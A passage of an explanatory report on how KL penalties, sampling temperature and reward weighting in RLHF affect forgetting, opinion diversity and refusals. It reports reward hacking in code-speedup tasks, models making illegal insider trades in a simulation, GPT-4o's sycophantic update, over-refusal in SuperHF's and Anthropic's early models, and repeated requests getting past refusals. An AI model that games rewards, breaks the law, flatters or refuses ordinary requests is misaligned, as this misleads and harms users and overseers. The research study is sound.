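Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty helps a model keep its earlier abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether how far a model moves in training predicts how much it forgets. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating example answers. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and coding.

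Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, while imitation caused much more for the same gain on the new task. The swapped divergence from the original model, KL(π_ref‖π), measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

The image experiment also helps separate the effect of distance from that of the training method. The model was shown a digit and could answer with any digit that matched it in being odd or even, so many different sets of labels were perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which set required the least divergence. A model trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

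None of the reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the models stayed close to where they started because they learned from their own answers, which they were already fairly likely to give. So setting λ to 0 doesn't necessarily cause much drift. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results, since reinforcement learning without a penalty could cause less forgetting than imitation but more than reinforcement learning with a penalty.

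*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Testing a model is therefore a better way for developers to find out what it has forgotten than relying on its KL divergence.

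### Reward hacking, refusals and opinions

A model that "hacks" its reward scores well without doing what the developers wanted. Baronio and colleagues saw this often in early experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When asked to write a faster version of a program, the model sometimes copied the original. It also wrote code that didn't work and added instructions to run the original if anything failed. The larger QwQ-32B sometimes rewrote only the easy parts of a program and left the slow part unchanged.

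Baronio and colleagues dealt with this by switching to the stronger model and scoring any program that contained the telltale code as zero. When a developer can recognise the cheating, correcting the score is more precise than raising λ, which also discourages honest improvements. A learned reward model is harder to correct because its errors are harder to find. But even with learned reward models, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only limited how far the model moved from its starting point and didn't improve true quality at a given distance.

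The KL penalty may also do little to protect behaviour that rarely comes up in training. Suppose training cuts a model's refusal rate for some kind of dangerous request from 99% to 1%. The divergence on those requests is about 4.5 nats. If they make up one in 1,000 training prompts, the average divergence rises by only 0.0045 nats. If the training prompts are all mathematics problems, the change adds nothing to the penalty. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that a small but well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

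None of the experiments in the table measured refusals or the range of opinions in a model's answers. The closest evidence on opinions is GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, where the usual penalty made no clear difference to the number of distinct answers. Shapira and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy did not vary λ in training.

Accuracy tests can't fill this gap. In the 60–40 example with an even reference model, the optimal models at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 could score the same on a mathematics benchmark, but the model at λ = 0.2 would give the minority's answer almost seven times as often. Asking each model the contested question 200 times would be enough to tell them apart.

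## Experiments on sampling temperature

Changing the sampling temperature, T, can change how often a model gives each view, without further training. Suppose that at T = 1 a trained model answers a contested question with view A 70% of the time and view B 30% of the time, where each view is a single token. At temperature T, the odds of A are (0.7/0.3)^(1/T).

| T | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
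| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 39.6% |

At T = 0, the model always states the leading view, which makes sense if B is a mistake or if the majority should decide. T = 0.5 favors the leading view less strongly, for the same reasons. At T = 1, the model answers in the proportions it learned, which may differ from the public's because λ and the reference model also shaped them. At T = 2, the model gives B more often than it learned to, which might correct for training that exaggerated a majority.

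But a high temperature T amplifies every rare answer, including errors. Suppose 70% of the model's answers express view A, 29% express view B, and 1% are nonsense. If the nonsense is always the same token, its share rises to 6.8% at T = 2. If it is spread over 100 equally likely tokens, its share rises to 42%, more than either view's share.

In theory, a high enough T can undo preference collapse, but it also raises the probability of unlikely tokens. In the earlier example, training at λ = 0.1 turned a 60–40 split into 98.3–1.7. Sampling at T = 10 would restore the original split, because only the product of λ and T matters when the reference model is even. But if the vocabulary also contained 100,000 other tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion, the model would give A or B only about once in 7,600 attempts at T = 10.

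For one-word answers, real models follow the formula closely. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sampled moral verdicts from two open models at T = 1 and compared how often each verdict appeared with the probability the model had computed for it. The effective temperature was 1.00 for one model and 0.90 for the other.

### Opinions and values at higher temperatures

Multiple-choice surveys are close to the one-token case. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had models answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, while playing members of groups such as Germans or conservatives. They measured how far the answers were from those of real members, with 0 as a perfect match. As T rose from 0.6 to 1, the distance fell from 0.235 to 0.213 for a model only told which group to play, and from 0.223 to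 0.192 for models trained on each group's online posts.

Invalid answers, such as those matching none of the options, also became much more common, so Williams and colleagues chose T = 0.9 as a compromise. Reversing the order of the options moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale, which suggests that many answers depended more on the question's layout than on any opinion.

No single temperature (T) suits every question, because raising it flattens a model's answers both where people agree and where they disagree. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were offensive or abusive and compared its answers with annotators' votes. In the dataset with the most disagreement (annotators were unanimous on 42% of texts), the distance between the model's answers and the votes fell from 0.51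 near T = 0 to 0.44 at T = 2. In the dataset with the least disagreement (86% unanimous), it rose from 0.15 to 0.20. A third dataset showed almost no change. Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that higher temperatures bring the model closer to human opinion, but their figures clearly support this only for the most disputed texts.

When models write freely, T has much less effect on how varied their expressed values are. The main evidence comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset. About 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers written to express different values, and 21 models wrote their own answers to the same everyday prompts. Zhang and colleagues placed answers on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with economic and physical security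 ("survival") to concern with self-expression.

People's choices covered the whole map of values. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive quarter, even at a temperature of 1, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Of the sets of four answers from one model, 15% included at least one traditional answer and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Coverage did not rise steadily as temperature increased from 0 to 0.5 to 1.

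The 41% may understate how many people are content with what models write, because people could also choose an ordinary answer from Llama, an open model, and the main analysis leaves those choices out. Leaving them out doesn't affect the finding that the models' own answers lack variety.

This also matters for training, because developers usually use temperature sampling to generate the answers that annotators compare. If none of the four answers is traditional, nobody can vote for a traditional one, and no choice of η or α can recover that preference. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked better to ask a model for four answers representing diverse values in a single response. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%. Training on sets that one model made this way taught these preferences much better than training on separate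 samples from 21 models.

Other ways of adding variety also work better than raising T. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 contested questions to seven models and measured how much the opinions in their answers differed. Raising T from 0.7 to 1 had a negligible effect. Telling the model in one sentence that it had a particular occupation, such as elementary school teacher, increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of four cheaper methods. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that book reviews written in assigned personas covered more of the topics human reviewers raise than reviews sampled at different temperatures did.

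In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had models reason in different languages before answering in English. With 15 samples per question, mixing 15 languages at T = 1 gave about as many distinct answers as reasoning only in English at T = 2. They also measured the spread of four models' answers to values questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising T from 0.6 to 1 changed the spread by between −1 and +8 points, while mixing languages at 0.6 added 10 to 21 points. A wider spread does not necessarily match the views of any real population more closely.

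Temperature had a much larger effect in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026), which measured the share of people's responses that had a close match among a model's responses. The table shows averages for five open models.

| Task | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | Equal-sized sample of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses for everyday objects | 21% | 50% | 89% |
| Unrelated words | 22% | 55% | 89% |
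| Harry Potter fan fiction | 40% | 53% | 89% |

At T = 1, more of the models' responses also fell outside the range of the human ones. Yang and colleagues call such responses arguably less useful. On the first task, the share rose from 3% to 8%. But 10% of the human comparison group's responses also fell outside the range, so this is weak evidence that the models' unusual ideas were bad.

### Random words and varied views

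Raising the temperature helped least for fan fiction, the only one of the three tasks with long texts. Changing a word in a list of uses for a rope often changes the idea, but a paragraph about the minimum wage can be worded in thousands of ways and still express the same view.

Suppose a model has 990 ways of arguing for A and 10 ways of arguing for B, each with a probability of 0.1%. Its wording is already as varied as it can be, yet it argues for A 99% of the time. If temperature acts on whole answers, changing it has no effect here, because all the answers are equally likely.

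Real systems apply temperature (T) token by token, so its effect depends on which part of the text determines the view expressed. If the first word determines whether a response favours A or B, raising T from 1 to 2 raises B's share from 1% to 9.1%. But a view often emerges over several sentences, and each sentence in favour of A makes another one more likely. A higher temperature may then change the examples and phrasing but not the argument.

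This also helps explain why asking for four answers at once works so well. Separate samples are independent at any T, so a secular first answer doesn't make a traditional second one more likely. Within a single response, each answer can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can write something different.

When an answer is a single token, T never changes which option is most likely. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B choose between pairs of countries on several traits and compared the resulting rankings at temperatures from 0 to 1. On average, countries moved by at most about half a place out of 15. If a model favours one group's interests over another's, changing T will make the preference more or less consistent without reversing it.

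### Moral decisions and refusals

Temperature can matter much more when a model has to act after a long chain of text. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gave models a simulated job as a share trader in which they could break the law by using inside information, and ran the simulation 300 times for each model at each of 11 temperatures.

DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at T = 0 and 53.3% at T = 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small broke the law in 59–76% of runs, slightly less often as T rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to break it at every temperature, though they may have recognised the scenario, which researchers had published earlier. An evaluator who tested DeepSeek V3.1 only at T = 0 would have greatly underestimated how often it would break the law for a company using it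 at T = 0.6.

In a one-token choice, the rarer option's share would rise steadily towards one half as T increased. Its fall after T = 0.6 suggests that T affected the reasoning before the decision as well as the decision itself.

Rewording the scenario had an even larger effect. At T = 0.7, DeepSeek's rate of violations varied by 71 percentage points across versions with the same morally relevant details. In tests of nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three new scenarios, rewording shifted how often a model chose an option by up to 99 points.

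A low T can also make a weak preference look like a firm one. A model that leans towards a verdict by 51 to 49 will give that verdict every time at T = 0. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the consistency of models' answers to a moral questionnaire fell quickly as T rose. *EMNLP* (2025) found that T had little effect on the sophistication of models' moral reasoning. The two findings are compatible, since a model can reason at the same level and still reach different verdicts.

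Most of these tests use short answers, which may be a poor guide to the values a model expresses at length. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the values of five small models from quick choices in moral dilemmas and from ordered lists of arguments about the same dilemmas. They found only weak correlations between the two sets of values. Among arguments sampled at T = 0.9, the values were more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for broader social questions.

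Refusals are also less consistent at higher T. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. On average, the classification differed between the five attempts for 7.8% of requests at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. Some of the variation at T = 0 came from the judge model and from rounding in the hardware.

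The models did not become more compliant overall. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, perhaps because some responses were less coherent. The models were most consistent on requests concerning self-harm, where the rules are clear, and least consistent on requests for copyrighted text.

An average refusal rate hides this inconsistency. Two people who send the same borderline request may get different treatment by chance, which is hard to justify to the one who is refused. Users can also get past refusals by repeating a request, since a model that complies 5% of the time has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 independent attempts. A lower T makes treatment more equal, but it also makes the model repeat any mistaken refusal or compliance.

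### One temperature for many attempts

The theorem-proving experiment counted a theorem as proved if at least one of many attempts (K) succeeded, a measure called pass@K. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) used this measure to test whether the attempts should have different temperatures. They sampled four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically 1,500 times per question at each of 16 or more temperatures.

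For nearly every question, the chance of success had a single peak as the temperature T varied. Either the model was right at T = 0 and got worse as T rose, or it was wrong at T = 0 and did best at some higher temperature. The best mixture of temperatures beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but developers could get most of that gain by tuning a single temperature to K.

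Splitting a fixed number of attempts between two temperatures can solve fewer questions than using one compromise temperature, because each temperature gets fewer attempts. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures. Each question has a 5% chance of success per attempt at its own best temperature, almost no chance at the other's, and a 3% chance at a temperature in between. With 40 attempts per question, using the middle temperature for all of them solves each question 70% of the time, while giving 20 attempts to each of the two best temperatures solves each only 64% of the time. When the chances are small, splitting helps only if a question's chance of success at its best temperature is more than twice its chance at the compromise.

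Orly and colleagues also show that T matters most for questions that need roughly K attempts. The model solves much easier questions at almost any reasonable temperature and rarely solves much harder ones. A developer can therefore choose T mainly by how many attempts the user can make, without knowing exactly how hard the questions will be.

Pass@K ignores the failed attempts. A model that is right 5% of the time scores 99.4% with 100 attempts, but someone who asks once gets a wrong answer 95% of the time. The measure also needs a correct answer to check against. On the 70–30 question, ten samples at T = 1 would include view B at least once 97% of the time, but a chatbot's user normally sees only one sample.

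### When the user sees one answer

If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and users are split the same way, always answering A matches the views of 70% of users. Drawing an answer at random matches 58% on average. But if the model always answers A, supporters of B never get an answer they agree with, while a random draw gives them one 30% of the time.

The best case for drawing answers at random is that if a billion people ask the same model, it keeps view B in circulation, whereas always giving view A exposes everyone to the same view. Individual users gain much less, because they see only one view, aren't told it was drawn at random, and may get the opposite advice tomorrow. A lottery is a fair way to allocate something people can't share, such as a donated kidney, but an answer can usually mention both views.

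*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents every reasonable view, and "distributionally pluralistic" if its answers match a population's proportions. Temperature affects distributional pluralism much more directly than Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that training models to be helpful already moves them from distributional towards Overton pluralism, because the trained models write longer answers that combine information the original model would have given in separate samples. Comparing whole answers can therefore exaggerate how much variety training removes. Yao's study is less open to this objection because it counted the separate opinions within each answer.

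Current models' answers leave out many viewpoints. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,208 people in the United States judge whether models' answers represented their views. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that an answer covers every viewpoint. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that the range of views narrows once a user reveals their own belief, so people who have already taken a side are the most likely to hear only that side.

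Summarizing also requires deciding which views to include and how much space to give each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can appear more pluralistic just by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. Giving A and B equal space would make a 70–30 split look even, and on a question of fact it could make a misconception seem more credible. For most contested questions, the best short answer probably gives the main reasons on each side and, where good surveys exist, the share of people who hold each view. This tells the user more than either the leading view or a random draw could, and T affects little except the wording.

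A model cannot give a summary when it has to act. In the share-trading simulation, the model either made the illegal trade or didn't, and at T = 0.6 DeepSeek V3.1 made it about half the time. Few people would defend leaving such a decision to chance. Setting T to 0 would have prevented most of DeepSeek V3.1's violations, but it would not have helped with Mistral Small, which usually broke the law at every temperature.

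## What developers publish about how they choose the settings

Developers publish λ more often than the other three settings. They usually explain why they used a KL penalty, but they seldom explain why they chose that value of λ.

### Published values of λ

Ziegler and colleagues used fixed values for their summarization tasks, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For their style tasks they fixed the divergence instead. Training runs with the same λ but different random seeds had sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. They therefore adjusted λ at each step:

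next λ = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.

When the model drifts past the target, λ rises by at most 2% per step, so doubling it takes about 35 steps. The target was 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful ones, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token over the 24-token continuations. A target is easier to interpret than λ, but someone still has to choose it. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), most later implementations went back to a fixed λ.

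OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used λ = 0.02 to limit over-optimization. Unusually, it shows how people's ratings changed with λ. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. This is evidence for choosing 0.02, but raters scored answers one at a time, so their ratings couldn't show whether the model gave everyone the same view.

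Anthropic used a much smaller value, 0.001, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which says the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the model's reward by less than 0.1 points. A score gap of 0.1 between two responses corresponds to a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%.

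In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers set the penalty weight λ to 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. They found the penalty useful for stabilizing training and reducing reward hacking, which explains why they used it but not why they halved its weight for the larger models.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* comes closest to matching a reason to a number. It reports testing four penalty values between 0.01 and 0.05, choosing 0.05, and then lowering it to 0.0325 for larger reward models because better reward models are harder to exploit. This reasoning treats the penalty as protection against the reward model's errors.

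Most of the values from 2025 and 2026 come from training on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Hugging Face, the company that maintains the popular training library TRL, lists the settings of many such projects in its *Paper Index*. The index gives λ = 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and λ = 0 for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, three variants of the GRPO training method. Its source for the GSPO value is a comment on a proposed change to another library's code.

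*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength, λ, varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. DeepSeek's researchers give no values and don't name any domain that needed a stronger penalty. The omission matters because they trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one combined stage, so they presumably had to choose a strength for matters of opinion too.

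Two papers from 2026 differ in how much they explain their use of little or no penalty. *F-GRPO* drops the penalty and cites DAPO as precedent. *Euston*, which trains a model not to go along with false mathematical statements, sets it to 0.001. The paper says that such a low value lets the model move far from its starting point, which made it necessary to test the model's general abilities, and that nothing in the training objective opposes a loss of variety.

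| Year | Model or task | λ | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Text in a given style | Adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats | Makes training runs comparable |
| 2019 | Summaries | 0.1 or 0.03 | Variety; keeps the reward model valid |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 0.02 | Limits over-optimization |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | 0.001 | Follows earlier work; perhaps unnecessary |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 0.01 or 0.005 | Stability; less reward hacking |
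| 2024 | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.05 or 0.0325 | Better reward models need less |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, INTELLECT-2 | 0.001 | None in Hugging Face's index |
| 2025 | DAPO, Dr. GRPO | 0 | Not essential, according to Hugging Face |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not published | Best strength differs by domain |
| 2026 | F-GRPO | 0 | Follows DAPO |
| 2026 | Euston | 0.001 | Freedom to move away from the reference model |

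### Why the values are hard to compare

The values in the table are on different scales, so their apparent fall over time may not mean that the penalties became weaker. Ziegler and colleagues standardised their scores, as did Meta's researchers, who did so partly to balance the scores against the penalty. OpenAI only shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the example answers averaged 0, and Anthropic used the raw scores. If raw scores have a standard deviation of 3, λ = 0.01 after standardising is the same penalty as λ = 0.03 before it. DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score but, unlike the usual version, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

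Developers also differ in how they estimate the divergence from the tokens the model writes. The simplest estimate for a token, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, describes, is ln(π/π_ref). GRPO normally uses

π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1.

Both estimates equal the true divergence on average when the tokens come from the model in training, but they can differ greatly for a single token. If training has cut a token's probability to 1% of what it was, the first estimate is −4.6 and the second is 94.4. DeepSeek's researchers found that training on the second estimate pushes very strongly to restore the probability of such tokens, which makes training noisy and can make it unstable. They corrected this by multiplying each token's estimate by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Two developers could therefore publish the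 same λ but train under noticeably different penalties.

Readers can also learn little about minority views from the published values, because keeping such views requires a much larger λ. In the 60–40 question, with an evenly split reference model and scores on the raw scale, moving from an even split to always answering A raises the average score by 0.20 points. It also adds 0.69 nats of divergence, for which the penalty is 0.014 points at InstructGPT's λ and 0.0007 points at Anthropic's. Both penalties are far too small to keep the model answering B if training continues for long enough. Readers would therefore learn more from the divergence a model reached, broken down by type of question, than from λ alone. Anthropic's upper figure of 100 nats is an overall one, and a model could drop one side of every dispute while staying well below it.

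### Settings that the reports leave out

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's report treats η or α as a setting. Both use the Bradley-Terry formula without multiplying the score gap by anything, which fixes η at 1. The InstructGPT paper states that the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other. It also reports that its training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but does not use this number to fit the scores.

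Lambert writes that most reward models have no regularization beyond the standard loss. Llama 2 is an exception of a kind. Its reward model used the loss

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m),

where the margin m is larger when annotators rated the preferred answer as much better than the other. The larger m is, the wider the score gap has to be for the same loss. This takes information about strength of preference from what people say about it, so developers needn't infer it from how inconsistently people choose. But somebody has to decide how many points "much better" is worth.

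Anthropic's researchers also used the reward model's score directly as the quantity to maximise, and wrote that there was "no good reason" for this except that earlier work had done it and it was simple. In a footnote, they suggested that it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily, to improve the model's worst answers. This resembles choosing a negative α, except that the extra weight goes to the worst answers rather than the worst-served people. A model trained this way would give up some average quality to avoid occasional very bad answers, and how much it should give up is a value judgment.

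### How zero became a default

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced GRPO with a KL penalty in its formula. TRL's version keeps the penalty in the formula but sets λ to 0 by default. Hugging Face's documentation for the tool, *GRPO Trainer*, justifies this default by citing "several recent studies" in which the penalty turned out not to be essential. It names Open-Reasoner-Zero, and cites DAPO and Dr. GRPO as examples of what has become common practice. All three papers are about training models to reason.

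The default also saves memory and time, because at λ = 0 the software doesn't load the reference model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, that saves about 16 GB. But the software needs the reference model to measure KL divergence, so it records the divergence only when λ isn't 0. A developer who accepts the default loses both the limit on drift and the usual way of noticing it. Setting λ to a tiny positive number would restore the measurement but require the extra memory.

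Researchers can adopt a default by citing an earlier paper. F-GRPO's main experiments, for example, follow DAPO in setting λ to zero. F-GRPO also tuned λ for a comparison, but tried only 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.001 did better.

Setting λ to zero is fairly well justified for mathematics, because there is no learned reward model to exploit and a user who gets one valid proof loses little by not getting another. Neither reason applies to a model that learns from people's opinions. With λ = 0 and a pooled reward model, the optimal model always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%.

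TRL's other defaults make this worse, because they divide the scores in each group of attempts by their standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers for view A and four for view B on a contested question, and answers for the same view get the same score. The two scores are 0.04 points apart if people prefer A by 51 to 49, and 4.6 points apart if they prefer it by 99 to 1. Once TRL has subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, A's answers score 1 and B's score −1 in both cases, so a bare majority pushes the model towards A as hard as a 99 to 1 majority does. Under DeepSeek-V3.2's version, which only subtracts the average, the bare majority's push would be over a hundred times weaker than the larger majority's. TRL's users can turn the division off, but they would have to know that it matters.

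Learned reward models also make mistakes that a checking program doesn't. *SuperHF* (2023) describes a model trained with λ = 0 against a learned reward. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation violated community standards and could not continue. It gave similar replies to almost every question designed to provoke harmful answers, and to some ordinary ones. The reward model had evidently learned to treat refusals as safe, and with λ = 0, nothing kept the language model from refusing everything.

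Zero can still be a reasonable default for the purpose Hugging Face describes, and the documentation gives its reasons and explains how to restore the penalty. But a developer training a model on political or moral questions might copy a script written for mathematics and keep its penalty of zero. The reasoning studies wouldn't justify that choice, because they didn't measure whose views the trained model expresses.

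### Who sets the temperature

Developers use different temperatures at different stages and usually explain little about why in their reports. OpenAI generated InstructGPT's training answers at T = 1 but ran its automatic tests, including those for truthfulness, at T = 0. The test results therefore describe the answers the model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step, and a customer who used T = 1 would have seen other answers as well.

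Meta's researchers found that the best T changed as training went on. When they drew between 10 and 100 answers from a Llama 2 model after RLHF and kept the highest-scoring one, the best T was between 1.2 and 1.3. They concluded that developers need to readjust T as they update a model. So a value that suited one version may not suit the next, even if the customer's purpose hasn't changed.

Reasoning models have narrowed the choice of T for customers who build on a company's models. OpenAI's programming interface traditionally accepted values from 0 to 2 and Anthropic's from 0 to 1, both with a default of 1. Anthropic advised using values near 0 for analytical tasks and near 1 for creative ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, accepted only T = 1 when it came out in September 2024. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in February 2025, customers who turned it on could no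 longer change T. In November 2025, Google still let customers set T for Gemini 3 but strongly recommended leaving it at 1, warning that lower values could cause loops or worse results on difficult reasoning tasks.

Providers have sound technical reasons for fixing T. Developers often train reasoning models on answers sampled at T = 1, which is also TRL's default, and a long chain of reasoning gives any change in T many chances to cause errors. But fixing T also determines, for every customer, how consistently the model expresses its leading view. Suppose a model gives view A 70% of the time at T = 1, and a company wants all its customers to get the same answer. The company can't set T to 0, but it could ask 15 times and take the majority answer, which would be A 95% of the time and cost 15 times as much. A company that wanted view B more often would have to ask for it in the prompt.

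Most people who use ordinary chat apps have never had a temperature control. People who run open models on their own computers can still set it to any value, a choice that customers of closed models have partly lost.

### Balancing one reward against another

Companies usually train on several reward signals at once, and the balance between them can matter more than λ or T. Llama 2 had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta used the safety score for prompts it had marked as risky and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. Meta reported that 89% of the answers flagged at this threshold on its test set were unsafe, but that the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers but also flag more harmless ones. Douglas describes the same trade-off for significance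 levels, and few developers publish both kinds of error so plainly.

Anthropic's researchers reported that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, and annotators had marked the more harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid but not what a good reply would be. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

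The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become much more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In posts on 29 April and 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

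A made-up example shows how much a small change in such weights can matter. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. The honest answer leads by 0.1 points if the main signal and the ratings are weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but trails by 0.2 if they are weighted 0.6 and 0.4. At λ = 0.1, with a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the optimal model gives the honest answer 73% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

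OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The tests it used to decide on releases didn't include a specific one for sycophancy. The update scored better on short-term approval, which was easy to count, but tuning against a metric can miss problems that the metric doesn't measure.

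The episode is limited evidence about reward weights because OpenAI made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. It also didn't publish the weights or an experiment that changed them one at a time. But the company had good reason to find out what went wrong, and its explanation fits the theory well. One such decision can also reach many people, since OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

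### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this information. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the key design choices in training, with the rationale and assumptions behind them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of the different parameters. On a natural reading, this covers λ, the weights on different reward signals, and the assumption that η is 1, so a developer would have to document its reason for choosing λ even if the reason was that it copied the value from someone else's script.

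However, companies have to give regulators this documentation only on request, and they don't have to publish it. The Act also exempts free and open-source models from the requirement unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. The public may therefore never see why a company chose a setting, even if the company has written down its reasons.

The model card for DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek, 2026) doesn't mention reward models, annotators, λ or T. It gives the model's size (671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time), its licence and a general account of where the data came from. On the later stages of training, it says that the research team produces question-and-answer pairs, a small portion of which may be based on user input. The company's technical report from the previous December is much more informative, since it at least says that the best λ varies by domain. DeepSeek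 has also released the model itself, so anyone with enough computing power can measure how often it takes each side of a contested question, but these measurements don't explain why.
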